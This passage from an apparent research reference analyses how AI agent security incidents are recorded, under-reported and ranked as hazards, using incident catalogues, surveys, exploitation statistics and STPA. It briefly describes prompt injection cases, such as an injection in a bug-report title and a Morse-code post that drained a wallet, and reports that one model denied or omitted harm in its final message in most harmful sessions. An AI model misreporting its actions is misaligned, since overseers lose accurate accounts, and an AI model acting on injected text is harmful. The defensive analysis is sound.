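The mix of sources also makes autonomy look more dangerous than the evidence supports. Among the 336 records, 8% of those for assistants and 54% of those for fully autonomous systems involve realized harm. But 76 of the 83 assistant records are disclosures or demonstrations, compared with 26 of the 59 for fully autonomous systems. When Kumar and colleagues gave each group in the full catalogue the same mix of sources, the shares were 42% for assistants and 45% for fully autonomous systems. Autonomy may still matter a great deal, but this catalogue isn't enough to tell.

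### Why ROGUE-AI found so few attacks

The registry has 92 records of realized harm from attacks and 87 from failures with no attacker. Wang and colleagues found 10 and 62, respectively.

The registry is broader than Wang and colleagues' catalogue, but this doesn't explain the difference between them. Wang and colleagues count only language-model agents that acted through a tool. The registry also includes cases in which the AI was only a target or a person acted on its output, as well as physical machines without generative AI. Limiting the registry to generative systems that acted widens the difference, leaving 44 attacks and 34 no-attacker failures with realized harm. The no-attacker total falls so far because 43 of the 87 failures involved physical machines.

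A more likely explanation is that the two sources differ in how they treat criminals who use their own agents. Wang and colleagues exclude incidents caused by a malicious owner, whereas the registry's attacks in the wild include misuse. Such cases could make up a good part of the 44, though the paper doesn't report how many. Wang and colleagues also keep ten attack campaigns from threat reports separate from their 72 incidents with real-world harm. Adding all ten would bring the total to only 20 attacks, compared with 62 failures.

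The search methods probably also affect which incidents are found. Many of the registry's sources are places where security specialists report attacks and flaws. Wang and colleagues' search agents started from areas of agent use, such as coding, and their sources include users' posts on X and bug reports on GitHub. A user whose agent has deleted their photos is more likely to complain on X than to file a security advisory.

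The two catalogues also count different units. The registry can have separate records for a flaw and its later exploitation, whereas Wang and colleagues count incidents. This probably has a smaller effect, since neither catalogue counts victims. The dates may also contribute a little, because Wang and colleagues cover 2025 through October 2026, and most of their no-attacker incidents are from 2026.

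A third count falls between the other two. In *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, Halamish and Tokarev (2026) started with 7,246 public reports and verified 344 as relevant to companies. In 188 of these (55%), an AI system caused harm with no attacker involved. Halamish and Tokarev work for Cyera, a data security company, and used a Claude model to sort the reports before reviewing them manually.

The article also breaks the damage down by type, which the registry paper doesn't. Its text lists 65 cases of deletion, 30 of disruption, 23 of hidden corruption, 19 of financial harm and 22 of exposed data or secrets, but its chart shows 69 for deletion, 29 for hidden corruption and 10 for financial harm. The counts are therefore unreliable, though deletion is the most common type in both.

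Deletion is also the most common outcome in Wang and colleagues' incidents with real-world harm, whereas their demonstrations of prompt injection mostly disclosed data. Attackers may rarely do what researchers have shown to be possible, or they may do it to victims who don't find out or don't tell anyone.

### From a loss to a public record

Some types of loss become public much more easily than others. The entries below are judgements based on the cases in this report and on how the main disclosure laws work.

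| Loss | Will the victim notice? | Will anyone trace it to the agent? | Must the victim disclose it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data destroyed | Usually within hours | Often, from the agent's commands | Seldom, unless it was personal data |
| Data or code altered | Perhaps never | Seldom | Seldom |
| Data disclosed | Often only if a thief sells it or demands a ransom | Seldom, if the access looked normal | Often for personal data, seldom for trade secrets |
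| Credentials stolen | Often only after someone uses them | Sometimes | Usually only if they opened personal data |
| Service interrupted | At once | Sometimes, though the cause may be in dispute | In some regulated industries |
| Money taken | At once on a blockchain, later in ordinary accounts | Usually for a wallet agent, less often for a misdirected invoice | Seldom |

#### Noticing the loss

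SecureWorld's coverage of IBM's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* gives the average time to identify a breach as 183 days. If breaches through agents take as long to identify, one that began in early March 2026 and took the average time would have been found just as the registry closed. The average excludes breaches that nobody has found.

Incident counts leave out compromises that companies don't detect, and few companies are confident that they would detect one. In the Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026), 16% of respondents had high confidence in their ability to detect threats specific to agents, while 44% had little or none. After the Nx attack, most of the major organisations that Wiz contacted didn't know they were affected.

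Altered data may be the hardest loss to notice. Halamish and Tokarev give examples such as invented records that pass for real ones and fake test results that hide broken code. They acknowledge that their count almost certainly misses many losses that leave no trace.

#### Tracing it to the agent

Many companies can't easily tell from their logs whether an agent or an employee took an action. *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026) reports a survey in which 43% of organisations ran agents through shared service accounts and 31% let them act under a human user's identity. If the wholesaler's assistant sent out the price list under a salesperson's identity, the log would attribute the email to the salesperson.

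Baron's summary also states that 68% of organisations "cannot clearly distinguish" agents' actions from people's. This overstates the answers, because the 68% are those who couldn't do so "very clearly". In the same survey, 69% agreed that they could trace an agent's actions back to the context or the person who started them.

An agent's own account of a session is a poor substitute for a log. In Wang and colleagues' replications, Gemini 3.5 Flash omitted or denied the harm in its final message in 77 of 136 harmful sessions.

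Companies and outside observers sometimes disagree about an incident's cause. Halamish and Tokarev attribute a 13-hour AWS outage to an internal agent that deleted and recreated part of a production environment. Amazon blamed misconfigured access controls, according to press coverage that Wang and colleagues cite. A catalogue that accepts Amazon's explanation would not count the outage as an agent incident.

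#### Deciding to speak

Victims often have little to gain from publicity. Only a small share of the organisations potentially affected by the Drift theft confirmed in the first few weeks that they had been affected. Some of the others may have lost nothing, but a company that fears alarming its customers has good reason to keep quiet about a leak.

The best general figures on reporting come from the *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026) by the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Of the businesses that identified a breach or attack, 40% reported their most disruptive one to anyone outside the business. The share that became public was probably much smaller, because incidents reported to an outside body need not be published. Many of the unreported cases must have been trivial, since about half of the affected businesses had experienced only phishing and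 the median cost of the worst incident was £0.

Cryptocurrency theft is unusually visible because anyone can see the transfer on a public blockchain, even if the victim stays silent. This may partly explain why the documented thefts of money through agents involve cryptocurrency wallets, while the misdirected supplier payment has only been demonstrated.

### What the law brings to light

Whether an organisation must report a breach depends mostly on whose data leaked, not on whether an agent leaked it. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, as adopted in 2016, gives an organisation 72 hours to tell its regulator about a personal data breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. The organisation must also tell the people affected if the risk to them is high. US states have their own laws for residents' personal information, and some publish the notices they receive. Meta's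 figure of 20,225 people became public this way.

A list of wholesale prices is not personal data, so its theft would normally trigger none of these duties. Under a rule that the Securities and Exchange Commission adopted in 2023, a company listed on a US stock exchange must disclose a cyber incident to investors within four business days of deciding that it is material. The theft of one price list wouldn't be material for most companies.

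Laws written for AI don't fill this gap. The EU's AI Act provides for makers of high-risk systems and of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents. An office assistant is usually not a high-risk system, and an incident counts as serious under the act only if it leads to outcomes such as deaths, major damage to property or disruption of critical infrastructure. California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires developers of the largest models, but not companies that use an assistant, to report critical safety incidents.

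The industry has no standard way to report agents' security failures, according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026). A coalition of more than 120 organisations, including Nvidia, Cisco and CrowdStrike, proposed one in August 2026. Participating companies would have to disclose certain incidents and keep detailed records of what went wrong, but those with the most to hide might not take part.

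Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) point out in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that current incident reporting relies largely on public data, which leaves out sensitive material such as an agent's reasoning and browser history. Without it, an investigator may know that an agent sent a file but not whether an attacker's email or a careless request caused it to do so.

### Surveys of companies

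Surveys could in principle capture losses that companies don't disclose, and recent ones suggest that incidents are common. IBM (2025) found that 13% of organisations had a breach of AI models or applications, and IBM (2026) found more than 20%. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry non-profit, published two surveys five days apart in April 2026. In its survey for Zenity, 47% of respondents had experienced a security incident involving an agent in the past year. In its survey for Token Security, 65% had experienced an "AI agent-related" incident (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026).

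| Survey | Who answered | Who paid | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, 2026 | 602 organisations that had all suffered a breach | IBM | Breaches targeting AI models or applications |
| Cloud Security Alliance, for Zenity | 445 IT and security professionals | Zenity | Security incidents involving an agent |
| Cloud Security Alliance, for Token Security | 418 IT and security professionals | Token Security | "AI agent-related" incidents |

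Every sponsor in the table sells security products, and Zenity and Token Security also helped write the questionnaires they paid for. This is a reason to look closely at how the questions were worded, though it doesn't make the answers false.

IBM's figure covers only companies that had a breach, so the share among all companies must be lower than 20-odd percent. It also counts breaches of any "AI models or applications", a much broader category than assistants and agents. The most common causes were compromised interfaces, applications or plug-ins (27%) and cloud misconfigurations (27%), which match the thefts through Drift and Context.ai more closely than they match prompt injection.

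IBM reports in its headline that one in four malicious breaches were "AI-enabled" and that these cost $6 million on average. In those breaches the attackers used AI, mostly for deepfakes and malware, so the $6 million figure should not be used as the cost of a compromised assistant.

In the Token Security survey, respondents with agent incidents reported data exposure (61%), disruption (43%) and financial losses (35%), and none reported an incident without a material effect on the business. In DSIT's survey, only 19% of affected businesses had any negative outcome. DSIT counts phishing emails, so its incidents are milder on average, but it is still hard to believe that none of the roughly 270 Token Security respondents with agent incidents had a harmless one. Perhaps respondents didn't count harmless events as incidents, or the questionnaire made "no effect" an unlikely answer.

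The Zenity survey found that agents had exceeded their permissions at 53% of organisations, but Zenity's chief executive says in the same press release that this is routine for "9 in 10". The higher figure apparently counts everyone except the 8% who said it never happens, so it would include people who didn't know.

Press coverage can also overstate the findings. In *Unchecked AI Agents Cause Cybersecurity Incidents at Two Thirds of Firms*, Infosecurity Magazine reported incidents "related" to agents as incidents that agents caused. If a thief stole an agent's token, the incident would fit the survey's wording but not the headline.

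Those 270 or so respondents outnumber the registry's 184 records of realized harm, which cover the whole world since 2022. Companies may keep nearly all their agent incidents private, or the survey may include many mishaps that no catalogue would accept. Both are probably true to some extent, but the published figures are not enough to determine how much each contributes to the gap.

The catalogues can also include surveys. OECD's *AI Agents Cause Security Incidents and Raise Corporate Risk Concerns* (2025), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, describes a report by the security company SailPoint in which 80% of companies using agents had seen "unexpected behaviors". Despite its title, the entry's explanation treats the harms as potential. OECD's *Rubrik Research Warns of Security Gaps* (2026) is another entry about a vendor's research. Treating every entry in the monitor as an event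 therefore means counting some marketing as incidents.

The catalogues also overlap. MIT's incident tracker uses a language model to relabel reports from the AI Incident Database, and Halamish and Tokarev drew on that database and the OECD's. If these sources all show the same trend, it may be because they contain the same reports.

DSIT's survey is a better model. It covers a representative sample of UK organisations, including those with no breach, and DSIT publishes copies of its main survey instruments. The survey already includes questions about AI. It found that 31% of businesses were using AI, adopting it or considering it, and that 24% of those had practices to manage AI security risks. But the survey's summary gives no figure for breaches through AI tools. If DSIT also asked whether an assistant or agent gave the attacker access in the worst breach, it could estimate the share of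 all businesses where this happened, though it would miss breaches that businesses hadn't noticed.

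## Should a hazard with no recorded loss count for less?

A recorded loss is a good reason to rank a hazard higher. If victims would probably have noticed such a loss and made it public, the lack of a record is a reason to rank the hazard somewhat lower. It is very weak evidence that no data quietly leaked, and it is never enough reason to remove a hazard from the list.

### The case for favouring realized losses

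If the furniture wholesaler has 30 hazards on its list and time to deal with five this quarter, harm to real companies is a better guide to which five to choose than the number of published attacks. Researchers choose their targets partly by what is new and interesting, and one prolific researcher can strongly affect a catalogue's totals, as one research site does in Kumar and colleagues' registry.

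Attackers also tend to choose simpler methods than researchers do. This argument is best known from an older branch of AI security, in which researchers fooled models by calculating gradients. A gradient shows how each small change to an input would alter a model's output. An attacker who can calculate it can find, for example, the few changes that would make a detector classify a phishing page as safe.

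Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argued in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* that attackers use simple tactics and that security teams have therefore given elaborate attacks low priority. They searched the AI Incident Database and found no incident that involved gradients. They also obtained data on some 9,000 web pages that a security company's working phishing detector could not classify with confidence in July 2022. Most were unlike anything in the detector's training data. The researchers looked closely at a few of the others and found evasion tricks known for decades.

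Their explanation is that attackers take the route to their goal that uses the fewest resources. Research papers usually measure this by the number of queries an attack needs, which leaves out the attacker's own time. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector, the winning team needed only 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-placed team needed 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied on their knowledge of phishing.

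Asked whether real attackers compute gradients, Apruzzese and colleagues answered only, "We cannot prove it (yet)". *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) still reports no concrete evidence of such an attack on systems that detect network intrusions, but it relies on earlier work by Apruzzese rather than a new search.

### Does the argument hold for agents?

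Most of the losses in 2025 and 2026 came from attacks less intricate than EchoLeak. The thieves in the Drift and Context.ai cases used stolen tokens, AIXBT's attacker used the operator's dashboard, and the Instagram hackers asked for what they wanted. In the Nx attack, ordinary code stole nearly everything of value.

But prompt injection is a fairly simple tactic. A gradient attack normally requires access to the model's internals and some mathematics, whereas an injection can be a few sentences of English that cost nothing to send. Cline probably lost its publishing token through an injection in the title of a bug report, and a post in Morse code was enough to start the theft from Grok's wallet. The economic argument therefore implies that attackers will use prompt injection wherever it is the easiest way to get something valuable.

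Most attackers so far have apparently found it easier to steal a token than to exploit a hazard with no recorded loss. That could change if companies follow the usual advice and tighten control of their tokens. Published research also makes such hazards easier to exploit, because a criminal can copy a method that took a skilled team weeks to find.

### The case against waiting for a loss

A record may be short only because the product is new. The Instagram takeovers began within two months of Meta introducing its AI support assistant, so a clean record before then was little evidence of safety. A similar problem arises whenever a company gives an existing agent a new permission. Even if the wholesaler's assistant had read mail for two years without trouble, that would be little evidence that it could also pay invoices safely.

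A demonstration can also come shortly before a loss. The flaw in Cline's build system had no known victim when Adnan Khan reported it, less than seven weeks before the unauthorised release.

Private reporting and an early fix may have prevented losses from EchoLeak, so the absence of recorded losses is a poor reason to take the next report less seriously.

Finally, some losses are too severe to wait for a recorded case before guarding against them. The wholesaler could survive a leaked price list, but perhaps not the deletion of its order database along with the backups, and it might suffer that loss before hearing of one elsewhere. A low estimate of the likelihood offers little reassurance if it is unreliable. The *STPA Handbook* describes an aircraft battery whose manufacturer calculated that its cells would vent once in 10 million flight hours, but two of the batteries malfunctioned within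 two weeks in 2013.

The severity argument can justify too much, because almost any hazard looks catastrophic if the analyst imagines bad enough conditions. It is most convincing when the analyst can trace a path to the loss through permissions the agent already has. If an assistant can't delete anything, the fact that a different agent wiped a database is not a reason to rank it near the top of the list.

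### How often do attackers exploit ordinary software flaws?

Ordinary software is the nearest precedent with good data. Researchers and vendors publish tens of thousands of vulnerabilities a year, each with a number on the public CVE list. *FIRST raises 2026 vulnerability forecast to 66,000 CVEs* (Salivio, 2026) reports that FIRST, an international association of security response teams, has raised its forecast for the year by several thousand. Empirical Security (2026) estimates that attackers ever exploit about 1 in 40 published vulnerabilities.

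Other counts differ, mainly because they rely on different evidence. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) lists 495 vulnerabilities for which evidence of exploitation first appeared between January and June. That was 1.4% of the number published in the same period, down from 2.7% in late 2023. Many of the 495 were old, so the 1.4% doesn't measure the share of new flaws that attackers will eventually use. The ratio fell largely because the number of published vulnerabilities grew by 45% in six months, while the number of newly exploited ones grew by 10%.

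The official US list, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's (CISA) catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities, is much shorter. It had 1,807 entries on 30 November 2026, according to 0dayNews' *KEV Catalog Comparison & Coverage*. That is about 0.6% of all published vulnerabilities. The monthly figures in KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026) show 146 additions from January to June, less than a third of VulnCheck's number. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, so it has an interest in a longer list. But it also runs real vulnerable machines as decoys, and CISA had listed only 12 of the 61 flaws it saw attackers use on them.

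So even with mature reporting, an official list can omit most of the exploitation that one company observes. The first evidence of exploitation can also come late. For 148 (30%) of VulnCheck's 495 flaws, it came more than a year after the flaw became public.

A record that a vulnerability has been exploited is weak evidence of the danger to a particular company. Cyentia's *A Visual Exploration of Exploitation in the Wild* found that half of all exploited vulnerabilities never appear in more than 0.02% of organisations, and fewer than 5% appear in more than 10%.

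#### Predicting exploitation

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates how likely attackers are to use each vulnerability, including those with no recorded exploitation. Its fifth version, released in June 2026, covers more than 318,000 vulnerabilities. According to Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here*, this version scores 0.633 on a measure of how well it ranks exploited vulnerabilities above the rest, up from 0.514 for the previous version on the same data. Random guessing would score about 0.025, and a perfect model 1.

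Empirical Security helped create EPSS and sells support for it, but EPSS beats guessing by a large margin. A company that instead fixed every flaw with a severity score of at least 7 out of 10 would have to deal with more than half of all published vulnerabilities.

#### The US government's rule

In June 2026 CISA (2026) issued a directive that tells federal agencies how quickly to fix vulnerabilities. The deadline depends on whether the vulnerability is known to have been exploited, whether outsiders can reach the system, whether attackers can reliably automate the attack, and whether the attack gives total or partial control. Disclosure of all the system's information counts as total control. The deadlines below come from CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree*, a guide to applying the directive.

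| Outsiders can reach it | Automatable | Control gained | Deadline if not on CISA's list | Deadline if on the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Total | 3 days | 3 days, plus a check for intruders |
| Yes | Yes | Partial | 14 days | 3 days |
| Yes | No | Total | 14 days | 3 days, plus a check for intruders |
| Yes | No | Partial | 60 days | 14 days |
| No | Yes | Total | 60 days | 3 days, plus a check for intruders |
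| No | Yes | Partial | 60 days | 14 days |
| No | No | Either | Next major upgrade | 14 days |

Known exploitation shortens the directive's deadline in every row except the first, but the directive doesn't require agencies to wait for exploitation before fixing a flaw. An agency has three days to fix an exposed, automatable flaw that gives an attacker total control, even if nobody has ever exploited it. It has 14 days to fix a flaw that is listed as exploited but is hard to reach and gives only partial control.

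### Where the comparison breaks down

These statistics already include some of the software around agents. Of VulnCheck's 495 exploited flaws, 28 were in AI products. Attackers used two of these, both in the agent-building tool Langflow, to break in, collect credentials and install cryptocurrency miners. VulnCheck doesn't name a victim, and may have seen all of this on its own decoys. Neither flaw was on CISA's list at the time, although thenote.app's *CISA Adds Three Known Exploited Vulnerabilities to Catalog* records the listing of a different Langflow flaw.

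The comparison is weaker for prompt injection. A CVE number normally refers to one flaw in one product, and a patch closes it. A hazard such as "the assistant sends confidential data to an unapproved address" can result from many flaws. Microsoft closed EchoLeak, and a year later SearchLeak led to the same hazard. If 40 such flaws turned up over the life of a product and each had an independent 1-in-40 chance of exploitation, the chance that attackers would exploit at least one would be about 64%. Nobody knows the real figures for assistants, but the hazard clearly shouldn't be given the same low likelihood as a single flaw.

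Exploitation of an assistant is also harder to detect. Decoy machines can recognise an attack on a web server because it looks much the same wherever it occurs, but an injection in a private email never reaches a decoy. *What You Don't Know Can Hurt You* describes a network of decoy agents that Zenity Labs set up to watch real attackers. This should help, though it will mostly catch people who attack whatever they find online and would miss someone who had chosen the wholesaler in particular.

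A published flaw in a hosted assistant may be less likely to cause a later loss than one in ordinary software. When Microsoft fixes Copilot on its own servers, every customer gets the fix at once. Ordinary software can stay unpatched for years, which helps explain why attackers still start using old flaws.

Only 1% of the vulnerability disclosures in Kumar and colleagues' registry involve realized harm. The registry can record later exploitation separately, so this figure doesn't measure how many disclosed flaws attackers went on to use, and the registry can't be used to calculate an exploitation rate for agents.

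### What zero losses can show

Suppose n companies run the same assistant for a year and none suffers a particular type of loss. If each had the same independent chance p of suffering it, the probability of seeing no losses would be (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this probability 5%. Any higher p would produce at least one loss more than 95% of the time.

For small p, the natural logarithm of (1 − p)^n is about −np, and the logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so the bound is about 3/n. With 300 companies and no losses, it is about 1% a year. The true rate could be anywhere from zero to 1%, so the bound isn't an estimate of the rate.

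This assumes that every loss becomes known. If only a fraction r does, each company's chance of a known loss is pr, and the bound rises to about 3/(nr):

| Companies (n) | Share of losses that become known (r) | Upper bound on the yearly loss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | All | 1% |
| 300 | 10% | 10% |
| 300 | 1% | None, because the formula gives 100% |
| 100,000 | 10% | 0.03% |
| 100,000 | 0.1% | 3% |

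Finding no recorded losses across 100,000 companies would be quite reassuring about a type of loss that usually becomes public, such as a wiped customer database that takes a website offline. It would be much less reassuring about a stolen price list, for which r could easily be below 0.1%.

Outsiders don't know n for most products. A vendor's total number of customers would overstate n if only some of them had given the agent the relevant permissions. Nobody has measured r for most types of loss either.

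The companies also need to be independent of one another, and customers of the same vendor often aren't, as the Drift theft showed. If one break-in would expose all 300 customers, they count as closer to one observation than to 300, and with n = 1 the exact bound is 95%.

The bound also applies only to the period observed. If the 300 companies had used the assistant for one month, the 1% bound would be monthly, or about 11% over a year. The calculation also doesn't account for attackers changing their methods next year.

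### EchoLeak with and without a likelihood

STPA does not require analysts to estimate likelihood. They list a hazard if it would lead to a loss under what Thomas (2013) calls "worst-case environment conditions", however rare those conditions are.

An STPA analyst could have listed the hazard "the assistant sends confidential data to an unapproved address" before anyone had heard of EchoLeak. The demonstration would then add a scenario in which the data leaves in an image address. The analyst could use that scenario to derive a requirement, such as never letting the app contact an address taken from retrieved text. The lack of victims would not change this analysis. Microsoft's fix would close that scenario but would not remove the hazard.

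Risk scoring needs a likelihood, and a common method is a matrix that combines an event's severity with its probability. In the US military's version, a catastrophic but improbable event gets a "medium" rating, the same as a marginal event that happens occasionally. Someone scoring EchoLeak before the fix would probably call it severe, then have to choose a probability without any known victims. Choosing "improbable" would lower the score, even though the evidence couldn't show whether attacks were rare or victims rarely noticed them.

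CISA's table handles the flaw better because it doesn't require a probability. Copilot processed mail from anyone, and the attack disclosed only part of the company's data, so if customers had needed to patch EchoLeak, the deadline would have been 60 days, or 14 if attackers could reliably automate the attack. With evidence of exploitation, those deadlines would have been 14 and 3 days. Once the flaw was fixed, however, the table would no longer have applied to the hazard.

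Leveson, who developed the hazard analysis method STPA, argues in *Improving the Standard Risk Matrix using STPA* that likelihood is "impossible to predict with any accuracy" because systems and their surroundings keep changing. She cites a naval vessel that went into service on the basis of its official risk assessment, while the STPA results were ignored. Within two months, it hit a nuclear submarine in circumstances much like a scenario STPA had identified. Leveson calls this evidence anecdotal, and it doesn't show how many of the other scenarios STPA identified never happened.

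"Impossible" is also too strong for ordinary software flaws, where EPSS predicts attacks far better than guessing. But EPSS is built on data from hundreds of thousands of flaws and a long record of attacks, while an analyst scoring an agent has a few dozen documented attacks, most of them on other products.

Leveson proposes keeping the matrix but replacing likelihood with the strength of the controls that could prevent the hazard. An MIT thesis that Leveson supervised, *A System Theoretic Approach to Risk Analysis* (2021), develops a similar matrix. For EchoLeak, the analyst would rate the controls that kept Copilot's data from leaving the company. The main one was a list of approved sites, but the list included a service that would fetch any address. That made the control weak, whether or not anyone had exploited it. Control strength doesn't account for whether an attacker would want to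 get past the control, and recorded losses are the best evidence of that.

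## How can the record be used to order a list of hazards?

A company can use the public record to add a hazard to its list or move one up, but most of the list has to come from the company's own system. Before comparing hazards, an analyst should correct the number of recorded losses for how often each kind of loss becomes public, which can change the order. For losses that seldom become public, this correction is too uncertain to rely on, so the analyst has to rank those hazards by severity instead.

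### How published analyses choose losses and hazards

Published hazard analyses of AI agents mostly start from a scenario or a description of the system, not from recorded losses. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) studies an agent that runs experiments inside an AI company and can read its code and browse the web. The company's six possible losses are intellectual property, research productivity, reputation, money, legal compliance and the capacity to operate. Mylius lists four of the 18 hazards. The first is that the agent "transmits sensitive data to external entities", which can lead to four of the six losses. These hazards come from a threat model that Mylius assumes the company already has.

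In Mylius's approach, incidents serve to confirm or challenge the causes that the analysis has identified. Google used past incidents in a similar way in a pilot that Mylius cites. Over five months, two part-time engineers applied STPA to the reliability of a service and found defects that an earlier analysis could have caught. Catching them then would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

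Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, reconstruct a typical AI company's coding agent from public documents. They list six losses, which resemble Mylius's but include loss of human control over the company's code or infrastructure. Their eight hazards include an agent with more permissions than its task requires and a deployment that nobody can safely roll back. They decline to rank the hazards because data on how often they occur aren't public, and leave the ranking to people at a company who can see its incident history.

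Other analyses also work from scenarios or descriptions. Doshi and colleagues mention a real GitHub leak as motivation, but they analyse an imagined calendar agent. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) analyses a hypothetical agent that searches chats for bomb threats. In *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026), Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues use language models to generate the losses and hazards from a system description.

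Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that other analysts would plausibly produce a different set of hazards, so recorded cases are a useful check for omissions. An analyst might not think of a test suite that wipes the live database until reading about the Replit deletion and Wang and colleagues' replication of it.

People who build agents rank their risks, but apparently not by incident counts. For *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 developers at IBM and asked them to order five risks relevant to their own products. The developers mostly considered how bad the consequences would be for the product and how ready their system was to prevent them. Some sensibly ranked a risk higher because nobody yet understood how to prevent it. But 15 of the 35 described having limited responsibility for risks that came from other teams' components or seemed outside their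 own job, so a ranking by developers alone could neglect those risks.

A company can also use its own monitoring data to rank hazards. Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, tested this on an early-stage system for auditing accounts, using synthetic documents. They classified findings by severity, probability and exposure, then sent 243 to people for investigation and 10,210 to automated tracking. Such data don't depend on anyone's decision to publish, but they can still miss failures. The monitors couldn't distinguish documents with planted errors from clean ones, because defects in how the system's parts fitted together hid the difference.

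### A procedure

The first two steps below follow published practice. The rest, and the way they fit together, are this reference's own synthesis and remain untested.

1. List the losses together with the people who would suffer them. Include customers and suppliers, whom a list written from the company's point of view can easily miss.
2. Derive the hazards from what the system can read, change and send. Do this before consulting the record, so that a hazard without a known case still gets onto the list.
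3. Attach each public case to a hazard according to the loss it shows, and note its level of evidence. Check the case against the most detailed source available. If it fits none of the hazards but could happen in this system, add one.
4. Count the realized losses of each kind and correct for likely under-reporting, using a range instead of a single figure.
5. Order the hazards for analysis. Use the corrected counts where they clearly differ, and severity where their ranges overlap. Put a loss that the company couldn't survive near the top whatever its count.
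6. Write down what would change the order.

Under these steps, a hazard stays on the list even if the record contains no case of it. It comes off only when a change to the system makes it impossible, for example when the company takes away the agent's ability to make payments.

Demonstrations and attempts in the wild belong in step 3 because they can reveal a missing hazard or a weak safeguard, but they should not be counted in step 4. The causes of each case are also worth noting. Ezell and colleagues sort them into system factors, contextual factors and the agent's cognitive errors, and their framework can be applied to hazards as well as incidents.

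### Correcting for under-reporting

*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* divides the path from a harm to a public database into six stages, from detecting the harm to fitting the database's definition of an incident. The biases at these stages multiply, so if 60% of the losses that reached each stage passed it, about 5% of all losses would reach the database.

If k losses of one kind are recorded, and each loss of that kind has a chance q of becoming public, the estimated total is k/q. For example, if five losses are recorded and the chance is one in four, the estimated total is about 20.

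It is difficult to estimate q. Wildlife researchers can estimate how many animals they missed from how often they catch the same one twice. Kumar and colleagues warn that duplicate reports across incident catalogues can't be used this way to estimate how many events nobody disclosed or found. Their sources overlap and aren't random samples. Surveys can help with one stage, as DSIT's figure for breaches reported outside the business does, but q as a whole remains a judgement.

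A range shows this uncertainty. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) recommends a related approach for comparing rates of harm, with bounds that widen as the share of unreported incidents grows. It also suggests starting from an industry's usual rate and updating it with the company's own incidents.

A single recorded loss shows that a hazard is real, but not how often a company should expect it. In 2012 a software error cost the trading firm Knight Capital $440 million in 45 minutes. The same paper infers from this loss a 98% chance of failure per software deployment. That figure is misleading because the calculation uses a case selected for its failure and ignores every deployment that went well.

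### A worked example

Suppose the furniture wholesaler uses a coding agent to maintain its online shop. The agent can change the code repository, manage the cloud account that holds the order database, and pay supplier invoices through the accounting system.

One hazard is that the agent sends confidential data to an unapproved address, which would harm customers if their details leaked. Another is that its commands can delete live data unchecked, which would harm staff and customers if the orders disappeared. A third is that it can pay an unverified account, which would harm the owners if the money went to a fraudster. All the counts and chances below are invented.

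| Loss | Recorded losses | Chance of becoming public | Estimated losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data theft | 12 | 0.6 | 20 |
| Deletion | 6 | 0.2 | 30 |
| False payment | 1 | 0.05 | 20 |

Data theft is given a high chance of becoming public on the assumption that most thefts involve personal data and are disclosed in breach notices. Companies can often restore a deleted database without telling anyone, and a false payment may look like ordinary invoice fraud. Data theft ranks first in the raw counts, with twice as many cases as deletion, but deletion ranks first once the counts are corrected for the chance that each kind of incident becomes public.

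The position of false payments is much less certain. If the chance of one becoming public is anywhere from 0.02 to 0.2, the single recorded case gives very different results:

| Chance that a false payment becomes public | Estimated false payments | Place on the list |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 50 | First |
| 0.05 | 20 | Joint second |
| 0.1 | 10 | Last |
| 0.2 | 5 | Last |

False payments rank above deletions if the chance is below about 0.033. Nobody could estimate such a small chance accurately enough to know whether it is below that threshold, so the two can't be ranked from the data.

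Deletion's lead over data theft is also fragile. If the chance of a data theft becoming public is 0.4 instead of 0.6, the two tie at 30, and if it is any lower, theft ranks first again. A chance of 0.4 is plausible because victims often don't notice that someone has copied their data.

Even if the chances are right, counts this small depend a lot on luck. If recorded losses follow a Poisson distribution, a standard model for rare independent events, the 95% ranges are about 10 to 35 for thefts, 11 to 65 for deletions and 0.5 to 111 for false payments. The last range spans more than two orders of magnitude, and *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* recommends giving no estimate when a range is that wide.

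#### Who was exposed

The estimated totals are also not adjusted for how many companies were exposed to each hazard. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 10,000 companies let an agent manage a cloud account and 1,000 let one pay invoices. Thirty deletions would then be a rate of 0.3%, and 20 false payments a rate of 2%. A company that allows both would be almost seven times as likely to have a false payment as a deletion.

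Without real figures for exposure, the analyst can't make this adjustment. But if few companies have granted a permission, the analyst should still treat a low count as only weak evidence that the risk is low.

#### Letting severity decide

The wholesaler can judge the severity of each hazard from its own safeguards. Suppose it keeps a tested backup of the order database that the agent can't reach, while the agent can pay an invoice of up to $200,000 without a second approval. Restoring the database after a deletion would take perhaps a day's work, while a false payment could cost $200,000, so the payment hazard should come first. If the only backup is in the cloud account that the agent manages, deletion should come first, because the company might not survive the loss of its order data.

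Public sources are less useful for judging severity. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) matched 1,901 AI incidents to the risks that US-listed companies disclose. When a company hadn't disclosed the relevant type of risk, the study couldn't distinguish an incident that cost the company nothing from one whose cost it didn't report.

#### A hazard with no recorded loss

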